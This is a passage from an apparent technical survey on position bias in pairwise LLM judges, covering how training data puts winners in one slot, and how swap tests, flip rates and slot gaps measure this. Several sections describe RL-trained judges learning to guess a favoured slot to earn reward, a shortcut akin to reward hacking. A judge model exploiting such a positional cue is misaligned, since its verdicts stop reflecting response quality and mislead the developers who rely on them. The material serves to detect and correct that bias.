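Finally, a model solving a mathematics problem reaches a number and then matches it to a letter, and the shortcut can replace that matching step. A judge usually refers to the responses by their slot labels throughout its analysis, so a slot preference could shape the comparison itself. That would be harder to spot in the text than a mismatch between number and letter.

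No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a pairwise judge on data where the correct answer is in one position more often than the other, and then reported whether the judge's verdicts change when the answers are swapped. The closest experiments vary something other than the position of the correct answer.

*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated data dashboards, includes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 255 comparisons. When trained on both orders of each pair, the judge changed its verdict on 6.1% of test pairs after the order was swapped. Training on the original order alone, with the same total number of examples seen, raised that rate to 16.2% and lowered the share of first-slot wins from 51.0% to 42.9%. Agreement with human majorities fell by only one percentage point. The test had 99 pairs, and the 95% interval for the loss of consistency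 runs from 1 to 19 points. The experiment compared training on one order with training on both, so it does not isolate the effect of placing the correct answer in one slot more often. An earlier experiment in *OffsetBias* (2024) found that adding swapped copies of training pairs improved accuracy without significantly improving agreement between orders.

A preference for one position can also appear when the training order is random. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes a small network that reads a language model's internal activations for two replies and predicts which one a person preferred. After two passes through randomly ordered training data, the network was right on 94.9% of test pairs when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. This preference for the first reply was gone by the fourth pass. Accuracy based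 on both orders together stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% throughout. The network learned from labelled examples without reinforcement learning, so the result shows only that random order did not prevent a temporary preference in one small model.

### How winners end up in one slot

The simplest cause is the way datasets store pairs. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) lists the preferred response first, as is conventional, then flips the order when building training sequences. If a developer's script copies the responses into the prompt in their stored order, every winner lands in slot 1, as in the always-A data. The corresponding mistake occurred in Kirin's testing. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy because the preferred reply always came first in the test.

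A fixed reference response can have the same effect. *GRAM* (2025) scores a new response by placing a generated reference after it and computing the probability that the new response wins. If a developer trained a judge on comparisons in this layout and the reference usually lost, the winner would usually be in slot 1. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) also compares responses with a reference, but trains on each comparison in both orders.

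The risk of position bias is greatest when one source always supplies the winner. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic by reinforcement learning to tell an expert's answer from a model's answer. The expert's answer is the labelled winner in every pair, so a fixed order would always reveal it. As the model improves, the answers become harder to tell apart, which makes any positional clue more useful. The critic may also declare a tie for a partial reward $\tau$. If slot 1 holds the winner in a share $p \geq 0.5$ of the pairs the critic cannot tell apart, always guessing slot 1 gives an average reward of $p$ on those pairs, so declaring a tie is better only when $\tau > p$. With a fixed order, $p$ is 1, so guessing slot 1 always gives a higher reward than declaring a tie.

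Labels from another AI model can carry that model's slot preference into the training data. *Reels-RSI* (2026), a system that improves programs for making explainer videos, used an AI judge to compare new videos with earlier ones. The judge chose the new video in 48 of 48 votes when it came second and 14 of 24 when it came first. Because the voting scheme put the new video second twice as often as first, the new video won 86% of votes, compared with about 79% if it had appeared equally often in each slot. Across all votes, the judge picked the second video 81% of the time, so a new judge trained on those verdicts in the same order would see the labelled winner in slot 2 that often. Randomly assigning videos to slots before the first judge labels them would not fix this, because its labels would still favor slot 2.

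### Filters that remove one side

Filtering can unbalance data that started out balanced. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) put the two responses in random order, sampled 15 judgments per pair from the current judge, and discarded the pair if none was correct. If the judge prefers slot 1, this filter is more likely to discard a pair when the better response is in slot 2.

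Suppose the judge picks slot 1 with probability 0.95 on pairs whose responses it cannot tell apart. When the winner is in slot 1, at least one of 15 judgments is almost certain to be right. When the winner is in slot 2, the chance is $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$. The filter keeps nearly all of the first group and about half of the second, so slot 1 holds the winner in about 65% of the unclear pairs that remain.

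The team then sampled equal numbers of examples with each verdict. On one benchmark, their trained judges' accuracy with the right answer first and second never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points. But equal totals do not guarantee balance among the unclear pairs. If 60% of the original pairs were clear and all of those survived the filter, equalising the totals would remove both clear and unclear slot-1 winners, so slot 1 would still hold the winner in about 60% of the remaining unclear pairs. Adding the reversed order of every surviving pair would restore exact balance.

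Filtering out easy pairs has the opposite effect. If the developer drops every pair on which all 16 verdicts are correct, the filter removes about 44% of the same judge's unclear pairs with the winner in slot 1 and almost none with the winner in slot 2. Slot 2 then holds the winner in about 64% of the remaining unclear pairs. Also dropping the pairs with 16 wrong verdicts avoids the problem, because a slot preference produces both kinds equally often.

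### Uneven labels in a judge of single steps

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that label imbalance affects a judge trained with GRPO. The judge reads one step of a mathematical solution, reasons about it and calls it correct or incorrect, earning the plain accuracy reward. It doesn't compare answers in different positions, but when one verdict is more common in training, it has the same incentive to guess that verdict.

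To label a step, the researchers sampled continuations from that point and checked how many reached the right final answer. Calling a step correct if any continuation succeeded made 70.2% of the labels positive. Comparing the success rates before and after the step made 56.5% positive. In early experiments, imbalanced data could make the judge call most steps correct, so the researchers discarded surplus positive examples until the two labels were equally common.

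One experiment tested the effect of not varying the correct answer's position, using a 7-billion-parameter judge with the second labelling rule. On the benchmark, ProcessBench, the judge must identify the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none.

| Problem set | Errors found: balanced | Errors found: unbalanced | Correct solutions accepted: balanced | Correct solutions accepted: unbalanced |
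|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 62.6% | 41.6% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2% | 29.8% | 48.2% | 65.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

Without balancing, the judge found far fewer errors on all four sets and accepted more correct solutions on three of them. Its overall score, which averages the harmonic means of the two accuracies, fell from 60.5 to 47.9. A modest imbalance seems able to do considerable damage, although the 56.5% figure comes from a smaller model's data and the imbalance in this run may have been different. Xiong and colleagues also found that learning stopped after about 200 steps as the judge's four verdicts per input became identical. It resumed when they loosened the upper clipping limit.

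When a judge grades single steps instead of pairs, developers cannot balance the data by reversing the order, so they must discard examples or change the reward. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes both options for a model that judges whether answers are correct. Developers can keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or give a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) gives a larger reward for spotting mistakes in data where 86.86% of sentences are correct.

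Larger rewards for the rarer label do not help a pairwise judge under the version of GRPO described earlier. All outputs in a group share the same label, so doubling the reward for slot-2 winners doubles both the distance of each reward from the group's mean and the standard deviation. GRPO divides the first by the second, so the advantages stay the same. A weight on the rarer label has an effect only if it multiplies the advantage after this division.

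## How does a swap test work, and what do its numbers mean?

A judge's preference for one slot can leave its overall accuracy unchanged, so developers look for it with a swap test. They count how often the judge chooses a different response when they swap the order, and note which slot it favors in those cases. Several of the numbers from this test have similar names but measure different things.

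### Running the test

The developer uses the same judge version, prompt template and decoding settings throughout the test. Researchers often set the temperature, one of the decoding settings, to 0 so that the model always picks the most probable next token and chance has little effect on the verdicts. The developer then turns each pair of responses into two prompts that differ only in the order of the responses. Whichever response comes first is called "Assistant A", so the test measures the combined effect of position and name. Zheng and colleagues separated these effects for Claude-v1 by renaming the assistants. The judge must see the two prompts in separate conversations because it could otherwise repeat its earlier choice.

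Each verdict names a slot, so the developer has to work out which response was in it. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a verdict for "Assistant A" in the swapped order counts for the response originally called B, a verdict for "Assistant B" counts for the original A, and a tie stays a tie. A stable judge therefore picks opposite slots in the two orders. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges failed this check 31.4% of the time on average, and the best failed 24.4% of the time.

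### What to log

One line per verdict is enough for every measure in this section, provided it has these fields:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pair identifier | 0137 | Links the two verdicts on a pair |
| Order | Swapped | Shows that both orders ran |
| Slot of the labelled winner | 2 | Separates the two accuracies |
| Raw verdict | "Assistant A is better" | Allows a second parse if the parser had a bug |
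| Parsed verdict | Slot 1 | Goes into the counts |
| Model checkpoint | Step 400 | Identifies the saved version of the judge |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, 2,048 tokens | Makes the run repeatable |

A dataset's stored order may put the better answer in slot 1 for some pairs and in slot 2 for others, so accuracy in either the stored or the swapped order mixes both cases. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to checkable questions, Whitehouse and colleagues measured 54.7% accuracy in one order and 54.1% in the other for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though its verdicts often flipped when the answers were swapped. If the stored order puts the better answer in each slot about half the time, the two accuracies would be close even for a judge that strongly prefers one slot. Grouping the same verdicts by the better answer's slot would reveal that preference.

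Some details apply to the whole run and need recording only once. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, say that reproducing their results requires the exact checkpoint revisions, prompts, parser rules and dataset splits. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, plan to release the raw response and reasoning for each of about 541,000 judgments, so that others can recompute the results or use different measures.

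A pair counts only if the judge gives a readable verdict in both orders. Shaik and colleagues took 2,400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and 2,396 were usable for Qwen3-8B but only 1,831 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the share of readable verdicts along with how the developer swapped or balanced the slots.

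### Four outcomes

If the judge must pick a winner, each pair ends in one of four outcomes. The last column gives invented counts for a test of 200 pairs.

| Outcome | Verdict, winner in slot 1 | Verdict, winner in slot 2 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct twice ($C$) | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | 110 |
| Wrong twice ($W$) | Slot 2 | Slot 1 | 20 |
| Slot 1 twice ($F$) | Slot 1 | Slot 1 | 55 |
| Slot 2 twice ($S$) | Slot 2 | Slot 2 | 15 |

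On the 130 pairs in the top two rows, the judge picks the same response in both orders. On the other 70 it flips, so one of its two verdicts is correct and the other is wrong. A developer who compares the chosen slots rather than the chosen responses would count the 130 stable pairs as flips and report a flip rate of 65% instead of 35%.

All the measures can be computed from the four counts and their total, $N = C + W + F + S$. The last column of the next table changes only how the 70 flipped pairs are split, from 55 and 15 to 35 and 35.

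| Measure | Formula | 55 and 15 | 35 and 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | $(F+S)/N$ | 35% | 35% |
| Accuracy, winner in slot 1 | $(C+F)/N$ | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, winner in slot 2 | $(C+S)/N$ | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Slot gap | $(F-S)/N$ | 20 points | 0 points |
| Mean accuracy | $(2C+F+S)/2N$ | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Position-consistent accuracy | $C/N$ | 55% | 55% |
| First-slot rate | $(C+W+2F)/2N$ | 60% | 50% |

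The accuracies in the second and third rows are the position-conditional accuracies, and the slot gap is the difference between them. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders. The first-slot rate is the share of all $2N$ verdicts that name slot 1. A stable pair adds exactly one slot 1 verdict whether the judge is right or wrong, so only flipped pairs can move the rate away from 50%. The first-slot rate always equals one half plus half the slot gap.

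A developer can calculate the flip rate, the slot gap and the first-slot rate without labels for which response is better, because the formulas use only $F$, $S$ and the number of stable pairs. Zheng and colleagues could therefore test judges on two answers from the same model. GPT-4's results in that test correspond to a slot gap of about 25 points, leaving ties aside.

In pseudocode, the whole test is:

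```
for pair in test_pairs:
    for order in (original, swapped):
        raw = judge(pair.prompt, pair.responses in this order)
        log(pair.id, order, winner_slot, raw, parse(raw),
            checkpoint, decoding)

C = W = F = S = dropped = 0
for each pair.id in the log of one checkpoint:
    v1 = parsed verdict where winner_slot is 1
    v2 = parsed verdict where winner_slot is 2
    if v1 or v2 is not a slot:  dropped += 1
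    elif v1 == 1 and v2 == 2:   C += 1
    elif v1 == 2 and v2 == 1:   W += 1
    elif v1 == 1 and v2 == 1:   F += 1
    else:                       S += 1

N = C + W + F + S
flip_rate = (F + S) / N
slot_gap  = (F - S) / N
```

This version sets ties aside with the unreadable verdicts.

### Why the flip rate needs the slot gap beside it

Both judges in the table change their choice on 35% of pairs when the order is swapped. For one judge, 55 of the 70 flips (79%) favour slot 1, so a response is more likely to win when placed there. The other judge's flips are split evenly, 35 to each slot, so neither slot has an advantage on average, even though order still affects its choices. A developer who sees only the flip rate cannot tell these judges apart, and correcting a preference for slot 1 would help only the first.

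Shaik and colleagues found flip rates between 31.5% and 50.4% for four small judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers. They caution that a flip can come from either a consistent preference for one slot or an order effect specific to one comparison. The flip rates alone therefore do not show whether any of the four judges has a slot preference.

The slot gap is just as incomplete by itself. A judge can have a gap of zero because it never flips, or because it flips on most pairs but equally often toward each slot. Opposite preferences on different kinds of pairs can also cancel, as with the judge described earlier that guesses slot 1 for code and slot 2 for conversation. The overall flip rate would at least show that some verdicts depend on the order.

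The number of pairs wrong twice helps interpret an even split of flips. If a judge tossed a fair coin for each verdict on unclear pairs and got all the others right, about a quarter of the unclear pairs would fall into each of the four outcomes. A judge with 35 flips in each direction would then get about 35 pairs wrong twice. The judge in the example got only 20 wrong twice, which suggests that it has some information about many of the pairs on which it flips.

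### Two identities

Mean accuracy equals position-consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate:

$$\frac{(C+F)+(C+S)}{2N} = \frac{C}{N} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{F+S}{N}.$$

In the example, ordinary accuracy is $55\% + 17.5\% = 72.5\%$. Flipped pairs get half credit because the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. As Shaik and colleagues point out, its accuracies in the two orders of such a pair must sum to one. Position-consistent accuracy gives no credit for flipped pairs, so it differs across the three equally accurate guessing habits compared earlier. It is 60% for always picking slot 1, 70% for a coin toss and 80% for following the response.

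Stable verdicts also tend to be correct more often. In the example, the judge is right on 110 (85%) of the 130 pairs where it does not flip, but only half of its verdicts are right on the pairs where it does. For the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, the verdict in the original order was correct on 60–69% of stable pairs and 47–51% of flipped ones. A stable verdict can still be wrong, because a judge can choose the worse response in both orders.

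The identity can reveal a problem in the data. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues measured accuracies of 67.4% and 42.3% in the two orders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a position-consistent accuracy of 32.3% and a flip rate of 37.4%. The mean accuracy is 54.9%, but position-consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate is only 51.0%. Unreadable verdicts are a likely cause. If the judge is right in one order and gives no readable verdict in the other, the pair adds to mean accuracy but not to position-consistent accuracy or the flip rate. This would have to happen in about 8% of pairs to explain the gap. For one of the judges they trained, the two sides of the identity agree to within rounding, at 58.5% and 58.4%.

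The second identity limits the slot gap. Since $F$ and $S$ cannot be negative,

$$\frac{|F-S|}{N} \le \frac{F+S}{N},$$

so the gap, in either direction, cannot exceed the flip rate. The two are equal when every flip favours the same slot. A log in which the gap is larger than the flip rate must contain an error or compare different sets of pairs. The rule also turns a published gap into a minimum flip rate. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the proof-writing model mentioned earlier, had a gap of about 85 points. If its two accuracies cover the same pairs, it flipped on at least 85% of them.

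The flip rate cannot exceed twice the mean error rate, because the judge makes one mistake on each flipped pair and two on each pair it gets wrong in both orders. At 72.5% mean accuracy the limit is 55%, and at 95% it is 10%. A judge that does well on an easy test must therefore have a low flip rate on that test, however often it flips on pairs it finds hard.

### Other names for the same measures

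Papers use different names for these quantities. *FiRE* (2026), a study of how language models judge translations, uses "position consistency" for one minus the flip rate. Its "position fairness" is the distribution of choices pooled across both orders, which includes the first-slot rate. Norman and colleagues define "position bias" as the distance between the first-slot rate and 50%. Without ties, that distance is half the size of the slot gap. They call the bias severe above 0.10, which is what the 55-and-15 judge would score. The score is an absolute value, so it does not show which slot the judge prefers.

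Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, meaning that it almost always gave the same verdict on the same input. Repeating a test in the same order therefore cannot replace a swap, because a judge that always picked slot 1 would give the same verdict every time.

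### A breakdown of real verdicts

Zhang and colleagues ran a swap test for *BayesJudge* on pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset. Three general-purpose models judged the pairs at temperature 0 and could declare a tie. The researchers sorted the pairs on which the verdict changed into those where the model chose whichever summary came first both times, those where it chose whichever came second both times, and a remainder. The remainder should be pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

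| Judge | Changed pairs | Slot 1 twice | Slot 2 twice | Mixed | Slot 2 twice, share of changed pairs | Slot 2 twice, share of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | 83.0% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 87.4% | 79.4% |

Zhang and colleagues give percentages of the changed pairs, so each judge has a different denominator (329, 142 or 908). The last column divides by 1,000, the number of pairs in their SummEval sample, and assumes that the counts cover the whole sample. GPT-4o-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 look almost equally biased toward slot 2 among changed pairs, at 83.0% and 87.4%, but Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose slot 2 in both orders nearly three times as often when all pairs are counted.

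The researchers also give the percentage of flips that favor slot 2 after leaving out the mixed cases. It is 91.0% for GPT-4o-mini (273 of 300 pairs), 64.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (68 of 106) and 99.9% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 (794 of 795). These percentages show the direction of the flips but not how common they are. Subtracting the slot 2 count from the slot 1 count and dividing by 1,000 reflects both, and gives −24.6, −3.0 and −79.3 percentage points. The minus signs mark a preference for slot 2.

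Readers cannot calculate accuracy from the table, because it does not show how many of the stable verdicts were correct. Claude-Haiku-4.5 may have chosen the better summary in all 92 of its stable pairs or in few of them.

### What a single order can and cannot show

Many logs contain each pair in only one order. If the developer assigned the orders at random, position-conditional accuracy can still be calculated by scoring the pairs with the winner in slot 1 separately from those with the winner in slot 2. The difference between these accuracies estimates the slot gap. The two groups contain different pairs, but random assignment makes them similar on average. Norman and colleagues randomised the slots for RewardBench, a benchmark that stored every preferred response in the first position.

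The first-slot rate is harder to interpret because it also depends on how often the better response is in slot 1. If that is the case in 60% of pairs, a judge that makes no mistakes has a first-slot rate of 60%.

Measuring the flip rate requires two verdicts on the same pair, one in each order, so a single-order log can only give bounds on it. Suppose accuracy is 82.5% when the winner is in slot 1 and 62.5% when it is in slot 2. The flip rate must be at least 20%, the gap between the two accuracies, and at most 55%, twice the mean error rate. Position-consistent accuracy could then be anywhere from 45% to 62.5%.

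For an individual pair, one order does not even separate a preference for a response from a preference for a slot. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simple model. Let $\theta$ be the judge's preference for response A over response B, and $\beta$ its preference for slot 1. The log-odds of choosing A are

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta,$$

depending on whether A or B comes first. With $\ell_{AB}$ alone, a high value could come from either term. With both, $\theta = (\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BA})/4$ and $\beta = (\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA})/4$. For example, log-odds of 3 and −1 give $\theta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, so the slot matters twice as much as the difference between the responses. Real judges usually output a verdict and not a probability, so a useful estimate of $\beta$ takes many pairs.

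Gondara and colleagues separate the two effects in a similar way, using verdicts on a scale from +2, a strong win for slot 1, to −2, a strong win for slot 2. They ran 500 comparisons in both orders with each of three judges. A preference for a response changes sign when the response moves to the other slot, but a preference for a slot does not, so averaging the verdicts over both orders cancels the first and leaves the second. The average was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favored slot 2, and +0.89 for Nemotron-30B, which favored slot 1. They also had the judges compare a response with itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called a tie at least 95.8% of the time, while Nemotron-30B did so only 42.3% of the time.

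A fixed order can distort results without any sign of it in the log. The same researchers ran a tournament in which the response listed earlier always took slot 1. On prompts with four candidates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last-listed response 44.6% of the time and Nemotron-30B chose the first-listed 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary between runs, placed a reference answer first in every comparison of its main experiment, and acknowledges that a position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates. Judging every pair in both orders would roughly double the cost, so the study proposes swapping a handful of nearly tied pairs. This could reveal a problem with few extra comparisons, but the flip rate on those pairs would not represent the whole benchmark.

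Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from one order, using the judge's internal activations just before the verdict. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, it rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This could help a developer decide which pairs to run again. However, training the classifier requires verdicts in both orders, and Shaik and colleagues say that developers still need to run a swap test on a sample of pairs in new settings.

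### A swap test inside the training run

Developers who train a judge on both orders of a pair can often run the swap test without calling the judge again. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders in the same training batch, so GRPO samples a group of verdicts for each order from the same version of the judge. A developer who logs the pair identifier can then match the two groups.

With several verdicts per order, every verdict from one order can be compared with every verdict from the other. Let $s_1$ be the share of slot-1 verdicts when the winner is in slot 1, and $s_2$ the share when the winner is in slot 2. The pair's flip rate and slot gap are

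$$s_1 s_2 + (1-s_1)(1-s_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s_1 - (1-s_2).$$

Suppose a judge sees the same pair eight times in each order. It picks slot 1 in seven of eight samples when the winner is there, and still picks slot 1 in five of eight when the winner is in slot 2. The flip rate, which is the chance that two samples, one from each order, favor different responses, is $(7 \times 5 + 1 \times 3)/64 \approx 59\%$. The slot gap, which is the judge's accuracy with the winner in slot 1 minus its accuracy with the winner in slot 2, is $7/8 - 3/8 = 50$ points. Averaging each measure over all pairs in a batch gives its value for that training step, and comparing checkpoints shows whether the slot preference is growing or shrinking.

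The two orders of a pair need to be in the same training batch. If the developer shuffles them separately, training may update the judge many times between the two verdicts, and a change of choice may reflect what the judge learned from those updates. The log should also include groups in which all verdicts agree, even if the training code discards them. A judge that always picks slot 1 produces such groups, so a log without them would understate its preference for that slot.

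Numbers from training batches are not directly comparable with those from a test at temperature 0, because verdicts are sampled with some randomness during training, which adds flips. The judge has also been trained on these pairs, and may have memorised some by the second pass through the data. Training logs are therefore best for following a trend, while an estimate for new pairs needs a separate test set with each pair judged in both orders.

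## When does a swap test mislead?

In a swap test, random variation in a judge's verdicts produces flips that can look like a slot preference. The test can also miss a real preference when a developer groups pairs by order, drops ties or averages over different tasks.

### Flips caused by chance

A judge that chooses at random favours neither slot, but it still flips (changes its verdict when the responses are swapped) on about half its pairs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour models from their own family, bases a test on this. If a judge picks response A with the same probability $p$ in either order, and the two verdicts are independent, it flips with probability $2p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 50%. The Llama and Qwen judges in the study stayed below that limit, so their flips could come from chance or from a mild slot preference. The study estimates that the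 Gemma judge followed the first slot in about 88% of its choices. A judge that did so regardless of content would flip on about 79% of pairs, which is above the limit.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) sampled 1,120 answer pairs and found that verdicts were inconsistent when the answers were swapped on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Only Llama3-8B's rate is too high for chance alone to explain. Chance can make verdicts inconsistent on up to 50% of pairs if the judge must pick a winner, or up to two-thirds if it may also declare a tie.

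Below the ceiling, the developer has to rerun pairs in the same order and see how often the verdict changes anyway. Let $u$ be the probability that the judge picks response A when A is in slot 1, and $v$ the probability when A is in slot 2. The swap flip rate minus the rerun disagreement, averaged over the two orders, is

$$\big[u(1-v)+v(1-u)\big]-\big[u(1-u)+v(1-v)\big]=(u-v)^2.$$

| Judge | $u$ | $v$ | Swap flip rate | Rerun disagreement | Difference |
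|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Mild preference for slot 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 9 points |
| Always slot 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The difference isolates the effect of order, but squaring makes small effects look smaller. The mild preference in the table gives a slot gap of 30 points but raises the flip rate by only 9 points. Squaring also removes the sign, so only the slot gap shows which slot the judge favours.

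*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats pairwise comparisons from political science with AI models, includes reruns with the order unchanged and with it swapped. Resending 493 requests without changes gave a different winner in 1.4% of cases. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of those flips came from the order. Low disagreement between identical reruns doesn't rule out position bias. Norman and colleagues found both highly repeatable verdicts and severe position bias in Qwen 3 8B, a combination they call the "consistency-bias paradox".

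Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes nearly all disagreement between reruns. Any verdict that still flips when the responses are swapped does so because of their order, but the effect may be tiny. If a judge favours response A with probability 51% in one order and 49% in the other, greedy decoding turns that two-point difference into a flip every time. A few reruns are therefore enough to confirm that the setup is repeatable, and the useful check is whether the judge picks one slot more often than the other in the pairs that flip.

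### Accuracy by order is not accuracy by winner's slot

Developers often report accuracy in the original order and again in the swapped order, and take similar numbers as a sign that the judge has no slot preference. This works only if the original order usually puts the winner in the same slot. Let $p$ now be the share of pairs whose winner comes first in the original order, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the judge's accuracy with the winner in slot 1 and slot 2. Then

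$$\text{original} = p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_2, \qquad \text{swapped} = (1-p)\,a_1+p\,a_2,$$

and the difference between them is

$$(2p-1)(a_1-a_2).$$

For a judge with a slot gap of 20 points, the two accuracies differ by 20 points if the winner comes first in every pair, by 4 points if it comes first in 60% of pairs ($p = 0.6$), and by nothing if it comes first in half of them ($p = 0.5$). Balanced test data, though good practice in other respects, therefore hides the preference completely. The formula is approximate for real data because it assumes that the gap is the same whether a pair is stored with the winner first or second.

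This explains how the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could score almost the same in both orders of PPE Correctness while often flipping its verdicts. On JudgeBench, its accuracy differed by 25 points between the two orders. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the winners were split evenly between the slots, so most of them were probably in the same slot in the original order. Comparing the gaps on the two benchmarks reveals little about whether the judge was more biased on one than on the other. Grouping the logged verdicts by the winner's slot fixes this and requires no further calls to the judge.

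### Ties and unreadable verdicts

Suppose the 200-pair test from the previous section had 50 more pairs on which the judge named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. It named the labelled winner on 30 of them and the other response on 20. The results would depend heavily on how the developer scored those 50 pairs.

| Rule | Flip rate | Mean accuracy | Position-consistent accuracy |
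|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 50 pairs | 35% | 72.5% | 55% |
| Tie is wrong, any change is a flip | 48% | 64% | 44% |
| Tie earns half a point, any change is a flip | 48% | 69% | 44% |
| Tie counts the same as the other verdict | 28% | 70% | 56% |

Researchers use several of these rules. Xu and colleagues follow JudgeBench in counting a tie as correct if the judge is right in the other order. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) give a tie half a point in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) exclude ties in *DIAL*. They collected more than 410,000 judgments in both orders from 21 judges, and 6.6% to 11.1% on each dataset were ties. Individual judges' tie rates ranged from 0.2% to 24.7%, excluding a further judge that declared a tie more than half the time. Counting ties as half a win for each response did not change their main conclusions.

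Dropping ties can hide a slot preference. A judge might pick the better response when it is in slot 1 but declare a tie when it is in slot 2. The judge favours slot 1 in every such pair, but the count excludes these pairs because one of the two verdicts is a tie. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that uneven tie rates can carry information about position.

Forbidding ties does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge would have declared a tie. A judge that splits its forced choices 60:40 between two responses might never have declared a tie, or might have declared one 90% of the time and split its remaining verdicts 60:40. A judge that would have declared a tie in both orders has to guess when ties are forbidden, so its verdict may flip. Flip rates from prompts that allow ties are therefore not comparable with flip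 rates from prompts that forbid them.

Unreadable verdicts cause a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues report their share separately from the shares of consistent verdicts and verdicts biased towards each slot. If a study counts them as wrong, position-consistent accuracy falls for a reason unrelated to position. A judge that decides each verdict by a fair coin toss would get 25% of pairs right in both orders on average. Xu and colleagues found that RM-R1-Distill-7B got 16.3% on JudgeBench. A strong slot preference could push a judge below 25%, since always picking slot 1 scores zero. But Xu and colleagues also report systematic problems with this judge's output format, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the failure comes from position.

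A developer can report the number of ties and unreadable verdicts for each winner's slot, and the lowest and highest flip rates those verdicts allow, instead of choosing one rule for counting them. In the example above, the range is 28% to 48%. If the range is too wide to support a conclusion, fixing the output format will help more than testing extra pairs.

### Preferences that cancel in the average

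The judge described earlier, which favours slot 1 for code and slot 2 for conversation, can have an overall slot gap of zero. If it flips on 30 of 100 pairs of each kind, the gap is +30 points for code and −30 points for conversation.

A real model's position preference can depend on the task. *JEV versus LLMs* reports two studies with nearly identical flip rates. In one study, the model favoured the second statement by about 3.6 points on a probability scale, while in the other it favoured the first by an average of only 0.3 points. Earlier documentation had described the same model as leaning towards the first option. These effects are modest, but a developer who measured the preference on one kind of question and corrected for it on another could have made the verdicts worse.

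Two benchmarks can also give the same judge very different flip rates because one contains more hard pairs. Suppose a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped on 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones. Its flip rate is 12% on a test with 800 easy and 200 hard pairs, and 33% on a test with 200 easy and 800 hard pairs. A developer can sort pairs by task and by difficulty, using a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the judge, such as how strongly human raters agreed.

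Searching many categories for position bias creates false alarms. Even if the judge has no slot preference, an average of one in 20 categories will look biased by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the categories before the test and using a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% for each of the 20 categories, guards against this.

### How much a small test can show

In the 200-pair example, 55 flips favoured slot 1 and 15 favoured slot 2. Each pair adds +1, −1 or 0 to the slot gap, depending on whether it favours slot 1, slot 2 or neither. The standard error of the gap is therefore

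$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{F+S}{N}-\left(\frac{F-S}{N}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.35-0.04}{200}}\approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 points. The gap of 20 points has a 95% interval of about 12 to 28 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different pairs would give 4.4 points instead, because it ignores the pairing.

McNemar's test asks whether the flips favour one slot more than chance would allow. If the judge has no slot preference, each flip is equally likely to favour either slot, so $F$ and $S$ should be similar. The statistic is

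$$\frac{(F-S)^2}{F+S}=\frac{40^2}{70}\approx 22.9.$$

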